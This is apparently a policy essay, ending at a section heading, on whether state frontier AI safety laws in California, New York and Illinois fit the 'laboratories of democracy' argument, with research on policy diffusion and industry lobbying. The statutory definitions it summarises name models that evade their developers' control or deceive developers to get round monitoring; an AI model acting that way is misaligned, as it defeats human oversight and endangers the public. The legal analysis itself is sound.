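# What the evidence on states as policy laboratories implies for state regulation of frontier AI

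## The laboratory argument and the state laws it is used to defend

Three American states have enacted laws on the safety of the most capable AI models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. Each law requires the companies that build these models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state office. Congress has enacted no comparable law, and people in American AI policy disagree sharply over whether it should override the state laws.

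Defenders of the state laws often appeal to an old idea about federalism, that the states are laboratories of democracy. One state tries a policy, the others watch the results, and the country keeps what works. If the policy fails, only the state that tried it is harmed. These are claims about how governments and companies behave, so they can be tested against evidence. They may hold for some policies but not others, and there is no reason to expect them to hold equally for a smoking ban in bars and a rule about AI-assisted bioweapons.

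### The ice case

The idea goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court case, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. A 1925 Oklahoma statute had declared the manufacture of ice for sale "a public business" and required anyone entering it to get a licence from the state's Corporation Commission. The New State Ice Company had a licence and, according to JTA's news report *Judge Brandeis Says Crisis Is Worse Than War*, had invested 500,000 dollars in its Oklahoma City plant. Ernest Liebmann then bought land and began to set up a rival business without applying for a licence, and the company sued in federal court to stop him.

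Liebmann answered that the licensing law arbitrarily restricted his liberty to enter the ice trade, which he said the Fourteenth Amendment protects. The Court sided with him and barred enforcement of the law (Dinan, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*). Justice Sutherland's majority opinion treated ice-making as an ordinary private business. It held that a legislature may not limit the number of people in such a business to control competition (summary in U.S. Reports, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, 1932). The majority also rejected the argument that Oklahoma was only experimenting, holding that a state cannot save a law that infringes constitutional liberty by presenting it as "a legislative experiment" (Justia).

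Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He noted that many people blamed the Depression on "unbridled competition". Some of them wanted the state to certify a need before anyone put new capital into an industry that already had too much capacity. Oklahoma's law was a small version of that idea, and Brandeis thought a state should be free to try it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* quotes his statement that "a single courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens wished, testing new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

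Brandeis was urging fellow judges, as Dinan puts it, to be cautious about limiting the discretion of states. Whether Congress should override a state was not at issue. His side has largely won on the question he did address. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that the Court never overruled the decision he dissented from, but that later rulings recognising broad legislative authority have in effect superseded it. In the AI debate, his sentence is used as advice to Congress and has to be judged on its merits.

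People who quote Brandeis often drop his last eight words, "without risk to the rest of the country." He could mention this condition in passing because the ice case met it so easily. If licensing pushed up the price of ice in Oklahoma City, the people who paid more lived in Oklahoma and could vote out the legislators responsible. Hardly any of the harm would have crossed the state line. Much of what states regulate does not meet this condition.

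### What has to be true for a state to be a laboratory

Brandeis's sentence and the comparison with a laboratory imply five requirements, although he did not list them himself. The argument for leaving AI to the states depends on how well those requirements are met.

1. States try different rules. An experiment needs a comparison, either with a state that has no rule or with a state that has another version of it. If every state passes the same text in the same year, nobody can learn what the text does by comparing states.
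2. Somebody can observe the results in time to matter. The price of ice shows up within a season. A rule against a disaster that may never happen, with or without the rule, gives its observers much less to go on.
3. Other governments act on those results. Policies spread between governments for all sorts of reasons, and political scientists call the spread, whatever its cause, policy diffusion. Learning is the part of it that the laboratory argument needs, in which lawmakers adopt or reject a policy because of what it did elsewhere. A legislature that borrows a neighbour's bill because the drafting is already finished has learned nothing about whether the bill works.
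4. The risks stay mostly inside the state. This is Brandeis's own condition. If the rule turns out to be too weak, or to cost more than it is worth, the people who suffer for it should be the people who could have voted on it. Economists call a benefit or harm that lands on outsiders a spillover.
5. The rule itself binds mostly inside the state. A state law has an extraterritorial effect when it changes what people or companies do beyond the border. Residents of other states then live under a rule that they did not choose, and they also stop being a comparison group.

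The last two are easy to confuse because both concern effects across state borders. If a state regulates a chemical plant loosely, the plant can poison a river in the state downstream, even though the rule binds no one there. A strict rule on food labels can change packaging across the country without endangering anyone. State AI rules could have either effect, or both at once.

The consequences also depend on which condition fails. If nobody tries different rules, can interpret the results, or acts on them, states fail as laboratories. A state's law may still be good for its own residents, and its failure to inform outsiders does them no harm. If the risks or rules affect people outside the state, those people have a claim to a say, which the American system gives them through Congress. Showing only that states do not learn from each other therefore weakens the case for state AI laws without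 making a case for federal ones.

A state experiment is a policy whose results other governments can observe and use while its risks stay mostly within the state. Much of what people call experimentation is only variation. Two states may set different deadlines for the same report because their governors struck different bargains with their legislatures, but nobody learns anything from the difference until someone compares the reports. Variation also has a respectable defence, that residents of different states want different things, but unlike Brandeis's argument, it doesn't require anyone to learn from the results.

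A state law can become a national rule that Congress never passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says this has already happened with frontier AI. It describes the three states' laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will run their models in those states as well as everywhere else. If so, the laws may be useful, and may even be what the country needs, but they fit the laboratory argument poorly, because a rule that operates everywhere leaves no untreated state for comparison and any mistakes in it affect the whole country.

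### Which models and which risks

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the RAISE Act, and its amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three share the same core definitions, in places word for word.

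They define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, has a general design, and can be adapted by users to many tasks. General-purpose chatbots run on such models. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and other material changes. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer, which has the heaviest duties, is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year.

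The compute threshold is a proxy for danger, chosen because a company can tell fairly easily whether a model exceeds it. The California legislature acknowledged this weakness, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose significant catastrophic risk and might then need further legislation. Under AGORA's text, the state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes.

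Catastrophic risk has a fixed size in these laws. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three courses:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
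- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the exceptions, a developer need not count information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, or harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. None of the three definitions requires that the 50 people live in the state or that the damage happen there. The harm the legislators described can therefore occur outside the state, which is already somewhat at odds with Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country."

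The laws also define four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report. Three require harm to have occurred: someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), resulting in death or injury; a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm; or a developer loses control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth, which can apply before anyone is harmed, is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

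### What the three laws require

The main duties compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |
| Coverage | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges | Same thresholds as California |
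| Published framework | Large developers must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, review it yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Same duty, with a description "in detail" | Same duty as California, from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
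| Audits | No duty | No duty | Yearly independent audit of large developers, from January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later |
| Whistleblower protection | Bars retaliation against employees responsible for critical safety risks; large developers must run an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Much the same as California |
| Penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one |
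| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

California's bill text does not include a starting date. The date above comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

All three acts centre on the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large developer describes its protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. The ten required headings barely differ between the states. The developer must explain, for instance, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but they must publish them and keep to them. The maximum fine for breaking a framework is the same as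 for never publishing one.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they settle on another schedule. Smaller frontier developers must file the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but the civil penalty clauses in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report faces no fine under those clauses.

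New York first enacted a somewhat different rule, then replaced it before it took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 after securing lawmakers' agreement to an amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. It replaced the entire original article, and much of the new text is California's wording. Even the legislative findings repeat California's observation that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks of this kind. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, and that the final act dropped both and lowered the fines.

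Illinois passed its bill with less trouble. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, sponsors from both parties, and no House amendment to the Senate's text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026, and describes the yearly audit as the significant step beyond California and New York.

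The audit requirement is the largest difference among the three laws. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency section, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because that section requires the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor is largely checking the developer against promises it wrote itself. Such an audit can catch a developer that skips its own tests, but it is much less suited to catching one whose tests were too easy.

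The remaining differences are smaller. New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large developers to share the cost of administering the law and to file a statement about their ownership and contacts, with a fine of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. New York's office, a new unit within the Department of Financial Services, may write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York's rules could diverge from the other two states' without another vote in the legislature. Illinois's transparency report requirement has no start date of its own, so it appears to take effect with the act in January 2027. That is a year before large developers must have the framework whose assessments the report is supposed to summarise.

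Lawyers describe the result in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues see Illinois adding to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three acts "substantially harmonized". "Patchwork" may be a fair description of state AI laws of every kind, but the texts of the frontier laws support "substantially harmonized". Their similarity makes compliance easier, but it also makes the first condition of the laboratory argument harder to meet. The differences the states are testing amount to a reporting deadline, a whistleblower chapter, a registration scheme, a schedule of fines and an audit.

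Even the audit is an unusual experiment, because the treatment applies to a company rather than a state. A large developer that sells its models nationwide will be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. Once the company is audited under Illinois law, there is no unaudited version of it in California for comparison. Researchers could still compare the company before and after the audit, or compare it with a developer that stays out of Illinois, if one does. But they could not measure the audit's effect by comparing Illinois with California, as they could with a licensing law for ice.

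The states will publish some information about results. Beginning January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The New York and Illinois acts take effect the same day. New York's summaries begin a year later, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029.

In California, Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which is Chapter 178 of the year's statutes (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

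### How federal law could displace them

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law, an effect called preemption. Preemption is express when Congress bars states by statute from regulating a subject, or from regulating it in certain ways. Courts can also find preemption when Congress has not stated it. They find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. They find field preemption when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that they infer Congress meant to bar all state rules on it, even those that agree with the federal ones.

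A second set of terms describes how much freedom the states keep. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days. If that rule were a floor, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, but a developer that took the full 15 days California allows would break federal law. If it were a ceiling, no state could require a report in less than seven days. A moratorium bans state regulation for a set period, and Congress can impose one with or without a federal rule to replace the state laws. If a moratorium covered these laws and nothing replaced them, developers would have no reporting duty under any of them.

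A federal floor lets states experiment only with stricter rules. A ceiling prevents them from trying stricter rules, and a moratorium stops all state experiments for as long as it lasts.

The drafters of the state laws expected some federal action and in effect agreed to defer to federal standards at least as strict as their own. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California and New York also let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard satisfies the state's reporting rule. Illinois extends this option to its whole act, provided that the federal standard also requires independent audits.

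California and Illinois allow their own cities less room to regulate frontier AI than they claim for themselves. AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains a clause that overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois declares the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. San Francisco and Chicago might also serve as policy laboratories, but both legislatures decided that cities should not set their own rules on this subject. A member of Congress who favours preemption could make the same argument about states.

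As of early October 2026, Congress has passed no statute preempting state frontier AI laws, although members have introduced bills to do so and President Trump has signed an executive order against state AI regulation. States have kept legislating, and some of the officials responsible give a reason that has little to do with Brandeis's laboratory argument. State senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, said in a release from his office that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". Newsom, in a statement quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), called for "sustained action from every level of government". McNerney's argument presents California as a substitute for a national regulator that does not exist. California can fill that role only if its rules have effects well beyond the state,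 and that reach is also the main complaint of those who want Congress to preempt them.

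## Whether states learn from one another's results

A state that wants to know whether a policy works can wait for another state to try it. The first state pays to write and administer the rule and suffers from any mistakes, while the others learn from the results for free. Economists call this free-riding. If enough legislatures do it, there will be few experiments to learn from. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) formalized this objection to the idea of states as laboratories, for politicians whose main concern is reelection.

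The temptation to wait for a neighbour's results depends on the odds of success. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model two states that each decide whether to run a trial that costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. A success is worth 1 to any state that uses the policy. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has an even chance of succeeding. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit is 0.5. If a neighbour with the same preferences is already running one, the state can expect 0.5 just by copying any success. Its own trial would help only if it succeeded and the neighbour's failed, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected benefit of 0.25 is less than the cost, so the state waits. But the second trial would have been worth 0.5 to the two states together, since both could have used the result. In general, a second trial is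 worth *p*(1 − *p*) to the state that runs it and twice that to the pair. When the cost lies between those two values, a useful experiment doesn't happen.

Strumpf (2002) showed in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation* that free-riding gets worse the more closely results in one place would match results in another. Frontier AI is close to the extreme case. The same few companies would publish the same documents about the same models under either state's law, so most of what California learns about its rule should hold for New York too. On this theory, the other states should wait for California's results instead of experimenting themselves. Strumpf also found that in this situation a central government would experiment more than local ones, although it has cruder tools and may experiment too much or too little.

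Callander and Harstad conclude that a state that knows its neighbours will copy it can discourage them by choosing a policy they would not want, even when another policy would serve it better. The neighbours then have to run their own trials, and no state's results are much use to the others. Callander and Harstad propose letting the states experiment first and then having the central government impose a single policy on all of them. The winning state keeps its own policy, so each state has a reason to produce a success that the others could accept. They call this a policy tournament. Stanford GSB (2015), the business school where Callander teaches, gives the example of national health reform, which drew on the plan that Massachusetts had enacted under Governor Mitt Romney. Under a tournament, some states end up with a policy that suits them badly, and the approach works only if the central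 government waits for the trials to finish.

### What happened with other policies

States enact new policies all the time, so free-riding does not prevent all experimentation. Some of the best evidence that other states pay attention to the results comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, a federal scheme that began in 1997 and let each state design its own coverage for children in low-income families.

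Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes that states made to their Children's Health Insurance Programs from 1998 to 2001. For each year, he paired every state with every other state and tested which features of the second state made the first more likely to change its program to resemble the second's. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it mattered more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. States were also more likely to copy states with similar politics, demographics and budgets, rather than simply following their neighbors.

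This is the kind of learning the laboratory argument needs, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Every state was running some version of the same program, and officials can count the number of uninsured children each year. Even so, it is hard to tell learning from coincidence, because two states with similar problems may adopt the same policy a few years apart without either having looked at the other. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared a model in which governments learn from one another with one in which each learns only from its own experience. They found that either model could produce much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion.

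An experiment avoids that difficulty because the researcher controls what officials see. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, surveyed local policymakers across the United States, showed them short descriptions of policies that other communities had tried, and asked whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested in learning about it. They were less reluctant when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Evidence of success can therefore make officials more willing to learn about policies they are ideologically inclined to oppose, at least among city officials answering a survey. Wanting more information about a policy is still far from voting for it.

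The broadest study of what legislatures have done over a longer period is DellaVigna and Kim (2025), *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*. They assembled 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each law in each year, they compared the states that had not yet adopted it with those that had, by location, population and economy, voting, and party control. They scored each kind of similarity from −1 to +1, so that the effects are comparable, and estimated how much each one raised the odds of adoption.

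Geography mattered throughout, with a coefficient of 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. Similarity in how states voted for president barely mattered in the 1970s (0.10) and 1980s (0.07), but its coefficient rose to 0.24 in the 1990s and 0.48 in the 2010s. By the 2010s, party control was the strongest predictor. For a state where one party held the governorship and both chambers, earlier adoption by states under the same party had a coefficient of 0.64. These coefficients are changes in log odds. If a state starts with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, roughly the recent average, a coefficient of 0.64 raises that chance to about 9 percent, and a coefficient of 0.42 raises it to a little over 7 percent.

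States under the same party might adopt the same laws because their voters want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by adding survey measures of what voters in each state wanted, along with migration between states as a stand-in for the flow of information. The effect of party control hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.55 in the pooled data for 2000 to 2020, while the effect of geography fell by over a third. They also found that, from 1990 to 2020, coming under one party's full control raised a state's yearly chance of adopting laws that leaned that party's way by about two percentage points, relative to laws that leaned the other way. They found no such effect from 1950 to 1989. The test based on changes in party control is better evidence of cause and effect than their other results, most of which are descriptive.

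Medicaid illustrates the change. When the federal government first offered states money for Medicaid in 1966, a state's politics did not predict when it joined. When the Affordable Care Act offered to pay the full cost of expanding the program until 2016 and 90 percent after that, Republican states held back, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

None of this proves that states have stopped learning, since party networks could be the channel through which legislators now hear what works. DellaVigna and Kim did not know how effective most of their 602 laws were, so they could not test directly whether good policies spread further. For a smaller set of laws that economists had evaluated, they found that party now plays a significant role in the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. This is awkward for the laboratory argument, since one would hope that good results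 help a policy cross party lines. Adoption has also become faster since 2000, which leaves less time for results to come in.

Grumbach had already documented the partisan turn in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, which followed state policy in 16 areas from 1970 to 2014. He found that a person's tax burden or right to an abortion depended increasingly on where they lived, and that state policy had become more closely tied to which party governed. His 2022 book, *Laboratories against Democracy*, challenged the laboratory metaphor itself. States now differ more, so there is more variation to learn from, but there is less sign that legislators are interested in lessons from states run by the other party. Volden's study period ended just as party was becoming the main predictor, so his evidence may describe habits that have since weakened.

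### How the frontier AI bills spread

In the summer of 2025, states were taking different approaches to frontier AI. The New York legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing models that pose certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that July. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner had introduced a bill that included third-party audits. California's legislature was still amending SB 53. These bills were developed in parallel, and none was modelled on another state's results, though others might have learned from the differences between them.

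*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes bills in New York and Michigan. An early version of the New York bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, along with some cheaper models built by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Michigan's HB 4668 bases coverage on spending rather than the number of computing operations. It covers a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer has spent over $100 million on models in the past year. The bill also lets the developer decide whether and how to report incidents.

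After California acted, drafts in other states moved closer to its text. California's final bill cut the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, adopted the new number. SB 53 also introduced loss of control over a model to American bills, and the same three states included it. New York dropped distillation, its own spending test and its ban on risky releases, and adopted California's thresholds. No state had yet applied either casualty threshold, so the choice of 50 over 100 was not based on evidence about which worked better.

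Nor could they have included it, as the dates show.

| Step | Date | Distance from the day SB 53 took effect (January 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New York's legislature passes its original RAISE bill | June 2025 | More than six months before |
| New York's governor signs it, with an agreement to rewrite it | December 19, 2025 | 13 days before |
| A Utah Republican introduces HB 286 | January 2026 | About three weeks after |
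| New York enacts the rewritten act | March 27, 2026 | 12 weeks after |
| Illinois enacts SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | Six months after |
| California's duty to summarise reported incidents begins | January 1, 2027 | One year after |

New York agreed to rewrite its law before California's SB 53 took effect, so it could not have learned from that law's results. Illinois had slightly more opportunity to learn. By July 2026 its legislators could have read the frameworks that developers had published under SB 53 and checked whether the companies were complying. But the large developers had published such documents voluntarily before any law required them, so legislators could have learned little from the frameworks alone about what SB 53 had changed. California's first annual report on incidents was still six months away.

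New York and Illinois mostly took bill language from California. This also explains why the free-riding theory, which predicts that states will wait for another state's results, fails here. If a legislature isn't looking for results, it has no reason to wait, and another state's finished bill makes legislating easier.

Illinois added one new requirement, a yearly audit, which it could not have learned from another state's experience because New York and California had both removed outside evaluation from their bills before enactment. CSIS reports that the proposal had met fierce opposition in New York. Illinois is therefore the only state running something like an experiment on a major point. A legislature that wanted to see the results would have to wait until after January 2028, when the audits begin.

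Many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups repeatedly took part in drafting AI rules in the states and in Europe, a process CSIS calls "coevolution". Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, and was also vice chair of a group working on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. State lawmakers also coordinated with one another. People who work on several drafts carry arguments between them, and some of those arguments are good. But this kind of learning comes from expertise, and it would happen even if no state had enacted anything.

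The pattern of adoption so far also fits what DellaVigna and Kim found. They simulated how a policy that California introduced in 2000 would have spread, using estimates from the 1990s and then from the 2010s. With the 1990s estimates, it spread through the West and to some politically or demographically similar states farther away. With the 2010s estimates, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. Democrats control the governments of all three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Three cases are too few to establish anything, and no one in the Illinois House voted against that state's law, so the subject is not obviously partisan within a legislature, though it can become so. DellaVigna and Kim found that state vaccination laws passed since 1980 had spread without regard to party, whereas the COVID rules of 2019 to 2021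 did not.

### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

Some of the convergence was deliberate. In early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to preempt state AI laws (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*). By May 2026 the industry's federal campaign was going badly. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept, an approach he called reverse federalism. He counted California and New York as successes.

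Lehane (2026) states this position most fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published nine days after Illinois enacted its law. He thinks a national framework would be best, but until there is one, states can build "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another, centered on a published safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. Congress can then adopt what the states have already agreed on. He warns that adding much else would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork that is hard to enforce and expensive for small companies. He also wants states to leave highly technical reviews, and decisions about serious national security risks, to federal experts with access to classified information.

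Lehane uses the phrase "laboratories of democracy", but he wants states to go on being laboratories "in areas beyond frontier safety", and suggests youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. On frontier safety, he asks them for uniformity. His position is coherent, but Brandeis's argument doesn't support it, because an experiment needs states to have different rules.

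Reverse federalism also inverts the tournament in Callander and Harstad's model, where states compete by producing a policy that works and the central government picks a winner after the trials. Under reverse federalism, the winner is the text that enough large states have already enacted, and a state can compete without learning anything.

It is harder to say how much of the convergence OpenAI brought about. Lehane has an obvious reason to claim credit, and lawmakers had their own reasons to harmonise, including the wish to answer complaints about a patchwork. Some of the resulting rules were also stricter than the weakest on offer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach, including audits. In June the company urged Congress to build on existing state measures, including the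 Illinois law, which its rival Anthropic also supported (Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). In September it endorsed four more California bills, one of them on biological threats that involve AI, the trade outlet Forkast (2026) reported. New requirements in one state are hard to reconcile with the advice that states should mirror one another, unless the other states are meant to follow California again.

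Of the three explanations, learning from results has the least support. Copying explains the shared wording, and much of the copying happened because both companies and legislators wanted rules to be consistent across states.

### Utah's HB 286

The most interesting attempt to carry these rules across party lines was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill close to California's, with the same computing threshold, a revenue threshold of $500 million and 15 days to report a safety incident. Unlike California's law, it would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. A Utah law would have been a modest experiment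 by Republicans, who control none of the states now regulating frontier AI.

Utah's HB 286 cleared its House committee without dissent but never became law. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., a memo opposing it. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), makes its case in one sentence, which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gives no reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the White House was pressing the sponsor to abandon the bill.

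Accounts differ on how the bill died. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, but the legislative trackers show that it never got there. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) records that the House "circled" the bill on February 5, meaning that it postponed the vote. The Better Utah Institute lists the bill's return to the House Rules Committee on March 3 and no Senate action. Utah Public Radio (2026) also reports that the House set the bill aside without a final vote, on a motion by the Republican majority leader. It dates the White House statement a few days before that motion, while FastDemocracy's dates put the statement a week after it.

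If the House had shelved the bill before the memo, the memo cannot explain that decision, although earlier private pressure might. The memo could still explain why nobody brought the bill back. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation and that he understood the administration's concerns.

Either way, nobody had cited a bad result in California, because there were no results to cite. Republican legislators elsewhere could learn from Utah that the White House would oppose them. They may have learned a second lesson in June, when Fiefia beat the sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Many things besides an AI bill affect a primary, but the White House's opposition to Fiefia's bill did not stop him from winning.

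### Colorado, and what counts as a result

The clearest case of states reacting to another state's action is their response to Colorado's AI Act. The Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than frontier AI. It required the companies that build and use those systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Polis stated misgivings when he signed it and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how, and moved the date to June 30, 2026. The Act also drew lawsuits, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, weeks before the new date.

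Other states had been considering similar rules. Virginia's legislature passed one in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. A Texas representative introduced a broad bill that Bloomberg Government's commentary ranked among the most restrictive in the country, and Texas enacted something much narrower. A defender of the laboratory idea could call this a success, because one state went first, the others saw trouble and held back, and the first state corrected itself.

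No company ever had to comply with the main duties in Colorado's original Act, and no applicant for a job or a loan was treated differently because of them. The other states were reacting to forecasts of compliance costs and to the political fight in Denver. Whether that counts as learning depends on what one thinks legislators are trying to find out.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) notes that lawmakers can learn from a policy's political success as well as from its practical success. Gilardi (2010) studied cuts to unemployment benefits in different countries and found that right-wing and left-wing governments learned different things from the same foreign experience. Right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to imitate a cut if experience abroad suggested that a government could make it and still win re-election.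 Left-wing governments were less likely than right-wing ones to imitate a cut that seemed to go with higher unemployment.

There is some case for counting Colorado's troubles as information. If a law's own supporters twice fail to settle how it should work, the drafting probably has a problem, and a neighbouring state that notices this can avoid the same trouble. Careful researchers also cancel experiments at the planning stage, and doing so does not count against them.

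Still, an observation is evidence about a policy only if it would have looked different had the policy been better or worse. A fall in biased rejections would pass that test. Industry's forecasts and the governor's misgivings mostly fail it, because they would have been much the same whether or not the Act was going to reduce discrimination. Other states can learn from them how hard it is to pass such a law, and perhaps what compliance would cost, but forecasts of cost come largely from people who would have to pay. If every state backs away because of a forecast, no state produces the evidence that could show the forecast was wrong. The Bloomberg Government piece warned that AI companies could face 50 different safety standards, but a year and a half later, frontier developers face three very similar laws.

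CSIS makes a similar leap when it calls the states laboratories for frontier AI because they have tried out a range of bills, of which the strictest failed and the milder ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. A legislator in Massachusetts can learn from this which clauses a governor will sign and which ones companies will fight, but not whether a shutdown requirement would make an accident less likely, because no state has had one in force.

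## What state rules can teach about catastrophic risk

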